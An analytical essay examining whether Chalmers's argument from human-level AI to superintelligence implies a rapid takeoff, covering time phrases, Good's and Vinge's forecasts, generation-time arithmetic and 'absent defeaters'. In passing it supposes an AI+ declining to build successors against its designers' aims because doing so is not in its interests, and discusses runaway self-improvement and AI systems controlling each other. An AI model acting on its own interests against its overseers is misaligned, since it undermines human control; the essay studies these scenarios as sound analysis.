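# Does the argument from AI to AI++ show a rapid takeoff, or only that superintelligence will come eventually?

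## The three-step argument and its time phrases

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which a machine designs a more intelligent machine, which does the same in turn, until intelligence is far above the human level. The statistician I. J. Good described it in the 1960s. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers restated Good's idea as an argument with numbered premises, running from human-level AI to what he called AI++, or superintelligence. Whether the argument shows that superintelligence would come fast, or only that it would come, depends largely on two phrases Chalmers attached to his premises, "before long" and "soon after", and on how much time he let each of them cover.

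*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design still better ones, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

The argument doesn't specify how long each machine takes to design the next, so the inference holds whether an ultraintelligent machine needs a week or eighty years. The word "explosion" does suggest speed, and Good had used similar language before. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) expected an "explosive" development in science once people could teach a machine its own construction and ask it for a better design. He explained in a note that he meant far faster than anything that had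 happened before in any science. He thought medicine would then make "giant strides every month". But he was comparing this pace with that of past science, and he gave no figure for the time between one machine and the next.

### Three levels and three premises

*The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) begins by defining AI as artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

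These definitions only make sense if one can compare the intelligence of different systems. Chalmers assumed this for simplicity, and later in the paper reformulated the argument for people who doubt it. For this argument he measured intelligence by behaviour alone, so it does not matter whether the machine is conscious. He also distinguished intelligence from speed, so a program that thinks exactly as an average person does, but a thousand times faster, is AI, not AI+.

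His first version of the argument has no time phrases at all. There will be AI+; if there is AI+, there will be AI++; therefore there will be AI++. He then broke the support for the opening premise into two steps and added the qualifications, which gives the form that people usually cite:

1. Before long, absent defeaters, there will be AI. (Chalmers called this the equivalence premise.)
2. If there is AI, then AI+ will follow soon after, absent defeaters. (The extension premise.)
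3. If there is AI+, then AI++ will follow soon after, absent defeaters. (The amplification premise.)
4. So, before too long and absent defeaters, there will be AI++.

"Absent defeaters" means roughly that nothing, such as a disaster, a shortage or a decision not to proceed, stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. Good's reasoning supports the amplification premise, but the other two premises need separate support. Chalmers argued for the equivalence premise from brain emulation and evolution, and for the extension premise from the ease of improving most technologies.

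The two steps that share the phrase "soon after" differ greatly in size. Extension goes from the intelligence of an average person to just above that of the most intelligent person. Amplification goes from there to a level that Chalmers describes as at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

### How much time the phrases cover

Chalmers thought the precise values of the time phrases "not too important", but he defined them. "Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. "Before too long" is one "before long" plus two "soon after"s, which he treated as close enough to "within centuries", read loosely enough to allow an extra century or so.

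Chalmers chose both time spans to be cautious. Many advocates of the singularity expected human-level or greater AI within decades, but he defined "before long" as "within centuries" to keep the premise conservative and the conclusion still interesting. He defined "soon after" as "within decades" for the same reason, though he wrote that "within years" would not be unreasonable and that some people would suggest days or less for the step from AI+ to AI++.

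So the paper contains two readings of "soon after", one that Chalmers stipulated and a faster one that he found reasonable but left out of the argument. Awret (2012), in the *Introduction* to a journal symposium on the paper, merged them by giving the meaning as "within decades or years". Chalmers kept them apart in his reply to critics that same year, *The Singularity: A Reply*, where he repeated centuries and decades as the rough values and added only that "tighter readings are also possible".

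The reply also roughly indicates how many centuries he had in mind for human-level AI. Defending the route through brain emulation, he allowed until the end of this century for simulating individual brain cells well, another century for whatever structure remained, and another for the body and its surroundings. He called these seat-of-the-pants estimates. Even so, they show that "before long" is loose enough for someone who thinks human-level AI is two hundred years away to accept the equivalence premise.

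### Arrival, takeoff and existence

Discussions of the intelligence explosion often conflate three claims. The first is about when the first human-level AI will exist. The second is about the length of the takeoff, the passage from human-level AI to AI++. The third is only that superintelligence, or AI++, will exist eventually, however long it takes.

"Before long" concerns only when human-level AI arrives, while the two uses of "soon after" concern only how long the takeoff lasts. Without any of the time phrases, the argument concludes that superintelligence will come eventually, as in Chalmers's first, unqualified version. "Before too long" covers the wait for human-level AI plus the takeoff, so it doesn't indicate the length of either one separately.

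The forecasts that Chalmers collected from earlier writers are easy to mistake for predictions of the same event. He cited Good for an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge for greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky for a singularity by 2021 (from a 1996 article that Yudkowsky later marked obsolete), and the inventor Ray Kurzweil for human-level AI by 2030. In Chalmers's terms, Kurzweil was predicting when AI would arrive, Vinge when AI+ would arrive, and Yudkowsky when the intelligence explosion would happen.

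In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) argued for arrival and speed separately. He expected superhuman intelligence to arrive between 2005 and 2030, largely because computer hardware was steadily improving. He expected a runaway to follow, probably faster than any earlier technical revolution. When he asked what happens "a month or two (or a day or two) after that", he admitted that he had only analogies, chiefly the rise of humankind. A reader could accept either the hardware trend or the analogy and reject the other.

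Chalmers's forecast is a good test of the separation. In 2010 he wrote that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but he put the chance of it before 2100 at more than one-half. Sixteen years later, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argued in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* that it does. Marcus objected in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that much of the case for artificial general intelligence (AGI) rests on benchmarks, and that doing well on them does not entail general intelligence. Chalmers requires only that AI match an average human, judged by behaviour, which is an easier standard to meet than many definitions of AGI.

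If Chen and colleagues are right, human-level AI arrived in little more than half the time that Chalmers would have found surprisingly short. His equivalence premise would be true with centuries to spare, but we still couldn't infer from it whether AI++ is two years away or sixty. If human-level AI instead first appears in 2150, Chalmers would have been wrong in the other direction, since he thought it more likely than not before 2100. The premise would still be true, because 2150 is within centuries, and the takeoff could still take anywhere from a week to a lifetime.

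This matters because forecasts of arrival vary widely. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, compares two of them. This year's *State of AI Report* contains the one-line prediction "AGI 2027", with no definition, while the median forecast from an expert panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute is 2050. The panel's AGI has to beat the top tenth of experts at 90% of non-physical work, for no more than five times the human cost. Some of the 23-year gap presumably comes from the difference in definitions. Forecasts have also been wrong in both directions. Good tentatively guessed 1978 in his 1962 essay. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked forecasts against the last 18 months and found that superforecasters and AI researchers had predicted progress that was too slow, and the heads of AI companies progress that was a little too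 fast. None of these errors is evidence about how long the takeoff would last.

The date when human-level AI arrives does affect the length of the takeoff, because the takeoff is measured from that date. Suppose AI++ exists in 2040. If human-level AI was already here in February 2026, the takeoff lasted at least fourteen years. Someone with a stricter standard, who dates human-level AI to 2037, would say it lasted three. People can therefore disagree about how fast the takeoff was because they disagree about when human-level AI arrived, even if they agree about what every machine could do in every year.

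Dates for superintelligence need similar care. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reported in November that experts think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027. A date that close limits how long the takeoff can last, since AI would have to go from human level to superintelligence by then. A distant date hardly limits it, because superintelligence in 2150 could follow human-level AI in either 2149 or 2030.

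The weakest of the three claims is that AI++ will exist eventually. The economist Robin Hanson thought Chalmers had proved nothing stronger, and complained that this conclusion was too weak to be significant. Measured IQ already rises by about three points a decade (the Flynn effect) and culture keeps developing, so intelligence would eventually reach any given level even without an explosion. Chalmers answered that Hanson had ignored the "crucial temporal element". At three points a decade, IQ would rise 90 points in 300 years, which is enough to reach AI+ but far short of AI++. As for culture, Hanson himself had observed that an increase on the scale of mouse to human took about the last 100,000 years.

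This answer seems fair as far as it goes. The time phrases matter, because a conclusion limited to centuries is a good deal stronger than one with no limit. But Chalmers was comparing the process with the Flynn effect, which is so slow that something could be much faster and still take most of a century.

### What counts as a fast takeoff

The usual scale for judging whether "within decades" is fast comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Its chapter *The kinetics of an intelligence explosion* (Bostrom 2014) sorts takeoffs into three classes by duration. A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. Bostrom also insisted on the distinction, made in the argument above, between takeoff and the arrival of human-level machines. He pointed out that someone could expect a very long wait for such machines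 and still think the takeoff would be very quick.

Bostrom's start and end points differ a little from Chalmers's. Bostrom's takeoff begins when a machine roughly matches a representative human adult who has the information sources and technological aids available in a developed country. It ends at "strong superintelligence", which vastly exceeds the combined intellectual capability of contemporary humanity. Chalmers defines AI++ by comparison with the single most intelligent human. Nobody knows how far apart the two end points are, so any comparison of durations is rough.

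The labels also vary by author. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, writing about what different scenarios after human-level AI would mean for present action, counted months, weeks or days as fast and years or decades as slow. A three-year takeoff is therefore moderate by Bostrom's definition but slow by theirs, so it is safer to give the number than to rely on the label. Here, a rapid takeoff means one that lasts a few years or less, which includes Bostrom's fast class and the quicker part of his moderate one.

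On that scale, Chalmers's argument allows a slow takeoff if its time phrases have the meanings he stipulates. Suppose human-level AI arrives in 2100, AI+ in 2140 and AI++ in 2180. Each stage comes four decades after the last, which counts as "soon after", and AI++ comes "before too long". All the premises and the conclusion are true, but the takeoff lasts eighty years, which Bostrom would call slow.

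"Within decades" is an upper limit, so a takeoff lasting a few hours would also satisfy it. The stipulated phrases are compatible with all three of Bostrom's classes and exclude only the far end of the slow one, where the passage from human-level AI to AI++ takes several centuries. This conclusion is stronger than eventual superintelligence but much weaker than a rapid takeoff.

Bostrom thought a slow takeoff improbable and expected any takeoff to be explosive. He based this on an analysis, separate from the three premises, of how much design effort would go into improving a human-level machine and how hard the machine would be to improve. One can reject that analysis and still accept all of Chalmers's argument.

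Chalmers's vocabulary makes the gap harder to see. In the 2012 reply he defined a singularity as "a rapid increase in intelligence to superintelligence", and in the next sentence described his paper as arguing for superintelligent systems within centuries unless certain defeating conditions hold. A few decades is rapid next to the 100,000 years in Hanson's comparison, but not in the sense Vinge had in mind when he wondered what the following month would bring. Even a takeoff of a few years requires reading "soon after" as "within years" in both places where it occurs, and the number of years must be small, since two steps of four years each would already take eight.

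## What the deduction itself says about time

Chalmers supported each of his three premises with a smaller argument. The phrases "before long" and "soon after" appear in the premises without justification, so any reason to expect a rapid takeoff has to come from the smaller arguments, and few of their lines mention time.

### The arguments for human-level AI

Two arguments support the equivalence premise, and in each of them "before long" qualifies a single line.

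The emulation argument has three premises: the human brain is a machine, we will be able to emulate this machine before long, and emulating it would produce AI. Emulating a brain here means simulating its internal processes closely enough to reproduce roughly how its owner behaves. Chalmers defended the second premise by arguing that a simulation can copy physical processes as closely as we like, and that people keep getting better at simulating biological systems. These are good reasons to think that we could emulate a brain eventually, but they support "before long" only because he let the phrase cover centuries.

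The evolutionary argument is that evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so people, who have some, should be able to produce it much faster. But evolution took hundreds of millions of years. People could work a thousand times faster and still need hundreds of thousands of years, so the comparison is better evidence that we can build AI than that we will build it this millennium. Both arguments also concern when human-level AI will arrive, not how quickly superintelligence would follow.

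### Extendible methods

For the step from AI to AI+, "soon after" comes from a definition. Chalmers defined an extendible method as one that people can easily improve, so that it yields more intelligent systems. His argument then goes roughly like this:

1. If there is AI, it will come from an extendible method.
2. If it comes from an extendible method, we will soon be able to extend that method.
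3. Extending a method that yields AI will yield AI+.
4. So, absent defeaters, AI+ will come soon after AI.

He thought that lines 2 and 3 followed immediately from the definition, so only line 1 was open to question. But "easily" supports "soon after" only if an easy improvement takes decades at most. On that reading, line 1 is itself a claim about time, namely that whatever method first gives us human-level AI will be one we can improve within decades. Concluding "within years" requires a stronger assumption about the method.

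Line 3 also seems to need more than the definition of an extendible method provides. Extending the method yields a more intelligent system, but AI+ has to surpass the most intelligent human. If the method starts with a system that only matches an average human, getting there could take several rounds of improvement. In his 2012 reply, Chalmers wrote that a small, finite amount of extendibility is enough for this step, which is true if the gap between average and top human intelligence is small.

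His evidence for line 1 was mostly the ordinary experience that computer products soon become obsolete. He expected that people could soon improve whichever method produced AI, whether a hand-written program, a learning algorithm or artificial evolution. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the AI researcher Toby Walsh (2016) objected, asking why we should expect to improve the learning algorithm soon when progress in such algorithms has been neither especially rapid nor easy. He argued that algorithms often reach a ceiling on a task and can't be adjusted to get past it. He added that deep learning had become much better at recognising speech and images but had not improved itself, and people still had to work hard to improve it.

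That last observation is now dated. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, lists cases where AI found better optimisation algorithms for training neural networks and a more efficient way to multiply matrices, though he calls them minor. The observation also never fully answered line 2, since people can do the extending. Walsh's complaint about slow progress is much stronger against "within years" than against "within decades", where it is fairly weak.

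Brain emulation isn't an extendible method, because a perfect emulation of a person is only as intelligent as that person, and more accurate emulation can't improve on that. Chalmers compared it with biological reproduction, the standard way of making human-level intelligence, which also can't be extended just by doing it better. But in his reply he made emulation his main argument for the equivalence premise, so the route to AI that he relied on most doesn't lead to AI+ by itself.

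He repaired the argument by widening line 1 to say that AI comes either directly from an extendible method or from another method that soon leads to an extendible one. For example, emulated researchers could run on faster hardware or in large clusters and look for an extendible method. People could modify the emulations, or study them to learn how the brain works. He also thought that if AI is possible, it should be possible through learning or evolution.

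The repair is plausible, but it adds another "soon after". Suppose the emulations take forty years to find an extendible method and forty more to extend it to AI+. Each stage follows within decades of the last, but the whole step from AI to AI+ takes eighty years.

### The induction from AI+ to AI++

The argument for the last step is Good's reasoning in the form of a mathematical induction. Chalmers called the first AI+ AI₁, and its creator, whether human or machine, AI₀. The difference in intelligence between them is δ (delta), and a system is "significantly" more intelligent than another if it is ahead by at least δ. Every later machine, AIₙ₊₁, is one that AIₙ creates and that is significantly more intelligent than AIₙ. The argument is then:

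1. If there is AI+, there is an AI₁.
2. Whenever there is an AIₙ, there will be an AIₙ₊₁, absent defeaters.
3. If the sequence continues through every n, there will be AI++.
4. So if there is AI+, there will be AI++, absent defeaters.

Line 1 is true by definition. Line 2 depends on Chalmers's proportionality thesis, the claim that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. AI₀ could design AI₁, which is more intelligent than AI₀ by δ. By the thesis, AI₁ can then design something significantly better than anything AI₀ could have designed. The same reasoning applies to AI₂ and every machine after it.

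He needed the thesis to hold only within one class of systems, for one value of δ, and over as many generations as it takes to reach AI++ (he suggested a hundred as an example). But the philosopher David Thorstad thinks the evidence supports proportionality only at particular points in time, according to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his paper on the subject.

No line of the deduction specifies how long any step takes. The subscript n gives only a machine's position in the sequence, so the gap between AI₇ and AI₈ could be an afternoon or a century. Chalmers himself wrote that the conclusion "omits the temporal claim".

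He also gave a more formal version, which has no time variable either, for readers who doubt that intelligence is one measurable thing. Let G be any capacity we can measure with a positive number, such as programming ability. For each system, G′ is the highest G it could give to something it creates. G is "self-amplifying" relative to us if we can create a system with more G than we have, and if from then on every increase in G brings at least a proportionate increase in G′.

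Suppose people score 100 on G and can build a machine that scores 110, so that δ, now a ratio, is 1.1. Because the machine is 1.1 times as capable as its designers, the best machine it can build scores at least 1.1 times as high as the best they can build, which gives at least 121. The next can build one that scores at least 133, and the scores eventually pass any given number. Another capacity, H, stands for whatever we care about, and it rises as high as we like if G rises high enough.

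G′ is the best that a system could create, with no deadline. If it were defined as the best that a system could create within two years, say, the induction would limit the whole process to two years times the number of generations. But this would require a stronger premise than the one Chalmers defended, because a more intelligent designer might be able to build a proportionately better machine and still need four years to do it.

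### Steps that shrink

Machines could keep improving forever without reaching AI++. Chalmers gave the example of a 10% increase in intelligence that yields only a 5% increase in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Each machine would be more intelligent than its creator, but the total gain would never exceed about 21%, which is too little to reach AI++. Walsh similarly noted that if each improvement is half the last, a system may never more than double its intelligence.

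The AI researcher Drew McDermott thought this made the argument unsound. Chalmers quotes him as objecting that a series of increases, "each exponentially smaller than the previous one", will reach a limit. Chalmers replies that his definitions exclude such a series, because each machine has to exceed the one before by at least δ, a fixed positive amount.

The reply is logically correct. It also means that line 2 is false in McDermott's scenario, because at some stage no machine can make a successor better by δ. Chalmers accepted that one could question line 2, but thought that McDermott's formal point gave no reason to do so. So the disagreement is about the proportionality thesis, and Chalmers said he was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators had focused on it.

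McDermott also argued that no method is extendible without limit. Chalmers answered that extendible methods matter only for the step to AI+, not for the induction. He didn't expect a single method to lead all the way to AI++, since more intelligent systems would presumably keep finding new ones.

Shrinking gains don't always add up to a limited total. In *The Singularity May Be Near*, a reply to Walsh, Yampolskiy (2017) pointed out that the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … grows without bound, although its terms keep getting smaller. Suppose the gains follow this pattern, with 10% in the first generation, 5% in the second, 3.3% in the third and 2.5% in the fourth. Intelligence would then eventually pass every level, including AI++. But a hundredfold increase would take about 6 × 10¹⁹ generations. At one generation per second, that is nearly two trillion years, more than a hundred times the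 age of the universe. Line 2 is false here as well, since the gains eventually fall below any fixed δ, but superintelligence still comes eventually.

Chalmers argued that even if we are already close to the best possible algorithms, faster machines, and more of them, might still produce something very close to AI++. He imagined a being that could do in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project did in five years, and thought it might be as far beyond us as we are beyond a dog. But he stipulated that speed alone doesn't count as intelligence, which is presumably why he claimed only to get close to AI++. He gave no estimate of when such a being could exist.

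All of these replies are about how much each generation gains. Chalmers's δ is a minimum for that gain, and he set no limit on how long a generation can take.

### Changing the scale

Whether the steps shrink depends partly on how we measure intelligence. Chalmers conceded that if his argument succeeds on one measure, it almost certainly fails on some rescaled measure, perhaps a logarithmic one.

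Suppose a sequence of machines starts with a score of 10 and gains 10% per generation. The base-10 logarithm of the score then starts at 1 and rises by about 0.04 per generation. That is a gain of 4% at first, but only 2% by the time the logarithm reaches 2, and the percentage keeps falling. The machines become a hundred times more intelligent in 49 generations if we measure intelligence by the original score, but in 2,392 generations if we measure it by the logarithm.

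Rescaling can also create an explosion. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, imagined a world that consists only of chess, where perfect play has an intelligence of 1 and the best program at time t has an intelligence of t. As t approaches 1, the programs approach perfection without an explosion. If we instead measure intelligence as 1/(1 − I), where I is the original score, it goes to infinity at t = 1. The programs play the same moves on the same dates on either scale. Hutter thought the original scale more plausible, since a program at 0.501 is only slightly better than one at 0.5.

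On some measures the process can't continue indefinitely. *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (2019) ranks machines by the size of the computable ordinals they know, which are a kind of infinite number. If a machine knows the code of the machine it designs, and knows that the new machine is truthful about mathematics, the designer always ranks as more intelligent. A descending sequence of ordinals has to end, so a chain of such designs does too. The paper mentions a possible way around this, in which two machines design a third together and keep their parts of the code secret from each other.

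Chalmers responded by allowing only measures that agree well enough with our intuitive judgements of intelligence, so that whatever counts as AI++ is far more intelligent than we are. This rules out the strangest scales but still allows many others, because we can't judge by intuition whether a human is ten times as intelligent as a mouse or ten thousand times.

The scale we use to measure intelligence doesn't affect when a particular machine first exists, but it does affect the growth rate. As Walsh noted, exponential growth becomes linear on a logarithmic scale. So we can infer little about the length of the takeoff from the claim that intelligence will grow exponentially until someone specifies the scale, the rate, and which machine counts as AI++.

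### The hardware premise and the speed explosion

Chalmers noticed that his induction left out time and suggested an extra premise: AI+ systems will run on much faster hardware than we do, so each step from AI+ onwards is likely to be much faster than the step from humans to AI+.

This premise doesn't follow from the earlier ones. Chalmers treats intelligence and speed as independent, so a machine could be more intelligent than any human and also slower. The premise is still plausible given how fast electronic components are, but whether faster thinkers shorten research is a separate question.

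An older idea, the speed explosion, goes further. If human-level AI designed processors, each doubling in computing speed would also speed up the designers, so the next doubling would come sooner. In a 1996 essay that both Chalmers and Hutter quote, Yudkowsky started from the observation that computing speed doubles every two years. He changed this to every two years of work, and then to every two subjective years, meaning years as the designers experience them. Two years after AI reaches the human level, its speed doubles. The next doubling takes one year, followed by doublings in six months, three months and 1.5 months. The sum 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... never exceeds 4, so speed becomes infinite within four years.

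Hutter considered this the most compelling argument for a singularity. But in *Re: Singularity*, a message to a mailing list, Yudkowsky (1998) explained that he had meant the passage to illustrate positive feedback, not to serve as a technical argument. He didn't find the scenario plausible, partly because nothing justified continuing the doublings forever. He still expected a very fast takeoff for other reasons, such as nanotechnology, and guessed that the singularity would come between an hour and a year after the first AI with transhuman abilities.

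Robin Hanson had already objected to an earlier version in a message headed *Re: extropians-digest*. Hanson (1996) wrote that computer power isn't the same as smartness, and that Yudkowsky needed a more detailed argument for a doubling every two subjective years. The second objection is more damaging to the four-year sum. The historical trend was in calendar years, with human engineers whose speed hardly changed, so it doesn't show that engineers who think twice as fast would need half as long.

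Chalmers could accept Hanson's point about smartness, because he too regarded the speed explosion and the intelligence explosion as logically independent. A speed explosion by itself wouldn't produce AI+, so he combined the two. If each machine needs two subjective years to create a successor that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent, both speed and intelligence pass every finite level within four calendar years. He added that the laws of physics would eventually stop this, though probably at a level far beyond human ability.

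He credited the speed explosion to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff, whose version works rather differently. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, assumed that artificial researchers would become more numerous, without assuming that each one would think faster. Let c be the size of the computer science community, counting both people and machines, with today's human community as 1. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, and R the rate of spending on artificial researchers. Then

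$$\frac{dc}{dt} = Rx, \qquad \frac{d\ln x}{dt} = Ac.$$

In the left-hand equation, the community grows as fast as money can buy new members. In the right-hand one, computing gets cheaper at a rate proportional to the number of researchers working on it. Solomonoff chose A so that the human community alone would halve the cost of computing every four years. Under these equations, the community becomes infinite in a finite time for any positive R.

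That time depends on the budget. Solomonoff calculated that if one year's spending at the starting price buys as much research capacity as the whole human community has, his equations reach infinity after 4.62 years. With a tenth of that spending they take 11.11 years, and with a hundredth, 21.51. He warned that infinities in science usually mean that the equations are breaking down, and that his depended on computing costs continuing to fall. He still thought that the community could grow at least a hundredfold in about 11 years. This is an estimate of speed, but it relies on assumptions about prices and budgets that are not in Chalmers's three premises.

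### Adding up the generations

The time from AI+ to AI++ is the number of generations multiplied by their average length. If AI++ requires a hundredfold increase in intelligence, Chalmers calculates that reaching it takes log_δ 100 generations, where δ is the ratio of each generation's intelligence to the previous one's. He chose the hundredfold threshold only as an illustration. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, reaching that threshold takes 49 generations.

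The total then depends on how long each generation takes:

| Length of each generation | Time to a hundredfold gain |
|---|---|
| Always two years | 98 years |
| Always about five months | 20 years |
| One year at first, then 10% longer each time | About 1,057 years |
| Two years at first, then 10% more speed each time | About 22 years |
| Two years at first, then half as long each time | Just under 4 years |

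The proportionality thesis is equally true in every row, since each machine designs a successor that is 10% more intelligent. The takeoff would take a thousand years if each design were so much harder than the last that it took longer to finish, even though the designers were better. It would take 22 years if a designer who is 10% more intelligent also works 10% faster. Even with that speedup, the takeoff is well outside "a few years or less".

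Raising the threshold from a hundredfold to a thousandfold increase only raises the number of generations from 49 to 73. The size of each gain matters much more. At two years per generation, a hundredfold increase takes seven generations, or 14 years, if every machine is twice as intelligent as the last, but 463 generations, or 926 years, if the gain is 1%. Chalmers defines δ as the amount by which the first AI+ surpasses its creator, and he requires only that it be greater than zero.

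The hardware premise doesn't settle the total time either, because "much faster" than the human step isn't a number. Solomonoff dated the start of modern AI research to a 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth. Suppose that people reach AI+ in 2036, eighty years later, and that each further generation goes ten times as fast. Each generation then takes eight years, so 49 of them take 392 years. To finish all 49 in 20 years, each would have to go nearly 200 times as fast as the human step. Eighty years is a somewhat unfair baseline, since people had to invent the whole field before they could improve anything, and AI+ would not. But even a large fixed speed advantage can still leave a slow takeoff.

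The takeoff of just under four years has the opposite problem, because its last generation would have to design, build and start up a new machine in about a fifth of a microsecond. Any realistic process has some minimum length, and the total soon depends mainly on that minimum. If generations halve from two years until they reach three months and then stay there, 49 of them take 15 years. If the minimum is six months, they take more than 26 years. Even with a minimum of one month, they take about seven and a half.

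Ord argues that models of intelligence explosions have neglected the generation time. He describes the feedback in AI research as working in separate steps, and the generation time is the length of a step, which may be months or years. If it stays fixed, capability can't become infinite at a finite date, however fast the gains grow. That would require the generation time to fall rapidly towards zero. Ord expects any period of faster-than-exponential progress to end when the steps can't get any shorter. AI++ requires only a finite amount of intelligence, so his result doesn't rule out reaching it quickly, because the gains per step could be large or the steps could be short to begin with.

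So even if each generation comes "soon after" the last, AI++ may not come "soon after" AI+. If every generation takes twenty years, each arrives within decades of the last, as Chalmers's definition requires. But at a 10% gain per generation, AI++ is the 49th generation and arrives after 980 years, which is too late even for "before too long". At that gain, AI++ comes within fifty years of AI+ only if generations average about a year, and within three years only if they average about 22 days.

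## What "absent defeaters" takes out of the claim

A chain of ever better machines continues only if each machine actually builds the next. The calculations above assume this, but Chalmers did not. His deduction shows at most what people and machines would be able to build, and he added the condition "absent defeaters" to conclude that they will build it.

Chalmers explained in a footnote that someone will do something if they have the capacity to do it, are sufficiently motivated, and are in reasonably favourable circumstances. So if a pianist doesn't play a sonata, she can't play it, doesn't want to, or is in unfavourable circumstances, such as having no piano. Only the lack of motivation and the unfavourable circumstances are defeaters.

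He treated this rule as true by definition, and every premise relies on it. If people have the capacity to emulate a brain then, absent defeaters, there will be AI. If AI₇ has the capacity to design AI₈ then, absent defeaters, there will be an AI₈. A defeater can therefore occur before human-level AI exists, between AI and AI+, or between AI+ and AI++.

### Situational and motivational defeaters

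Situational defeaters are unfavourable circumstances, chiefly disasters and shortages. Chalmers couldn't rule out a global war or nanotechnology accident ending technological progress before AI or AI+ existed, or a disaster caused by the machines themselves. He also noted that most feedback loops in nature stop because they run out of something, such as energy. But he thought foreseeable energy supplies would probably last for many generations of AI+, and that AI+ systems would probably find more. He thought much the same about money. This is a reason to think the process could continue for many generations, but not that it would be fast. Even with enough energy for fifty generations, connecting the power for each one could take ten years.

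Motivational defeaters are disinclination and active prevention. People may lose enthusiasm for AI+ as it gets closer, and governments may use legal, financial or military means to stop it. An AI+ may also refuse to create a successor, either because people designed it that way or because it works out that a successor isn't in its interests. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel suggested building a defeater on purpose. His "AI Nanny", as Awret describes it, would be a mildly superhuman system with surveillance powers that either blocks the singularity forever or delays it until humanity better understands how to go about it.

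Chalmers thought motivational defeaters the most likely kind, although he found it far from obvious that there would be any. One difficulty is that they have to stop everybody. When he asked cadets and staff at West Point whether the US government might prevent AI+, the consensus was that it wouldn't, because a foreign power would then be more likely to create it first. He also considered the argument that a single AI+ that greatly valued creating better AI+ would make a singularity inevitable. He thought this might well be right if that system were the first AI+, but that other AI+ systems might be able to control it if it came later.

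### What does not count as a defeater

Chalmers avoided defining a defeater as anything that would prevent a singularity, because that would make his conclusion "near-trivial". The conclusion would be only that superintelligence will come unless something stops it. Even a proof that no machine can surpass human intelligence would count as a defeater, so it wouldn't refute the argument.

Under the definition Chalmers chose, a defeater stops an existing capacity from being used, so diminishing returns of the kind McDermott described don't count as one. They make the amplification premise false, and more motivation or electricity wouldn't help. Chalmers called such problems structural obstacles. He also recognised correlation obstacles, where a capacity such as programming ability explodes but the abilities we care about, such as doing science, don't improve with it.

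Awret's summary of the symposium slightly blurs the distinction. He writes that the author Pamela McCorduck thought "structural defeaters" more likely, unlike the AI researcher Murray Shanahan, who considered motivational ones. In Chalmers's terms, a "structural defeater" is a contradiction, because a structural obstacle means there was no capacity to defeat. McCorduck would therefore be rejecting the argument, while someone who expects a motivational defeater can accept all of it.

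Common objections to the argument divide up like this:

| Objection | What follows if it is true |
|---|---|
| People can't emulate a brain or build human-level AI in any other way | The equivalence premise is false |
| More intelligent machines are no better at designing machines | The amplification premise is false |
| Each gain in intelligence is half the previous one | The amplification premise is false |
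| A nuclear war destroys the world's chip factories | Situational defeater |
| Governments enforce a worldwide ban | Motivational defeater |
| AI+ systems don't want successors | Motivational defeater |
| Chips, power or money are scarce | Unclear |
| Safety rules hold back each new machine for months | Unclear |

Both of the unclear cases are about speed.

### Scarce chips, power and money

The first unclear case is resource limitations, which Chalmers raised himself. He wrote that there is a "blurry line" between circumstances that stop someone from using a capacity and circumstances that mean they never had it, and that resource limitations could go on either side. He added that this wouldn't matter much for his purposes. He is probably right if the question is whether AI++ will ever exist, but where resource limitations go matters a great deal for the claim that it will come "soon after".

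Suppose an AI+ could design and train its successor in a year if it had ten times the computing power that exists. Suppose also that factories and power stations need fifteen years to supply that much, and that the same delay recurs for every later generation. If AI++ is ten generations away, it would arrive after about 150 years, which is not "within decades" on any ordinary reading.

The same machines and dates can be described in two ways. If the shortage is a defeater, it doesn't refute the amplification premise, which only covers what happens when there are no defeaters. The AI+ had the capacity to build its successor in a year but couldn't get what it needed. If the shortage instead means that the AI+ lacked the capacity, the premise is false, because AI++ did not come soon after AI+.

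Treating shortages as defeaters makes the argument harder to refute, but it also makes it predict less. The argument then describes only how long the takeoff would last if there were enough chips. To predict how long it will last, we would also need to know whether there will be enough. Almost any project would go faster with more money, so a defender could blame every slow takeoff on a shortage, and "soon after" could never turn out to be false.

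The obvious remedy is to define "reasonably favourable circumstances" in advance. One could count ordinary costs and construction times as part of what it takes to build a successor, and count only unusual interruptions as defeaters. The usual wait for a new power station would then be evidence against a rapid takeoff, but a naval blockade that cut off the supply of chips would not. How strongly computing power limits the speed of research would also bear directly on whether the premises are true. Chalmers didn't draw this line, and he lists resource limitations among the situational defeaters without saying which ones.

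Chalmers doesn't seem to have relied on the more generous reading, though. The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen suggested that a lack of values might act as a resource limitation and slow an intelligence explosion. Chalmers replied that this limitation needn't arise, because Heylighen's only reason for expecting it was that values require a rich environment, and an AI can have one. On the more generous reading, he could have answered that resource limitations are defeaters and so leave the argument untouched.

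### Does a delay count?

A defeater "prevents" systems from using their capacities, so it isn't obvious that something that only delays AI++ counts as one. Chalmers's first example suggests that it sometimes does, since he wrote that a nuclear war might "set back our technological capacity enormously", and even an enormous setback is a delay.

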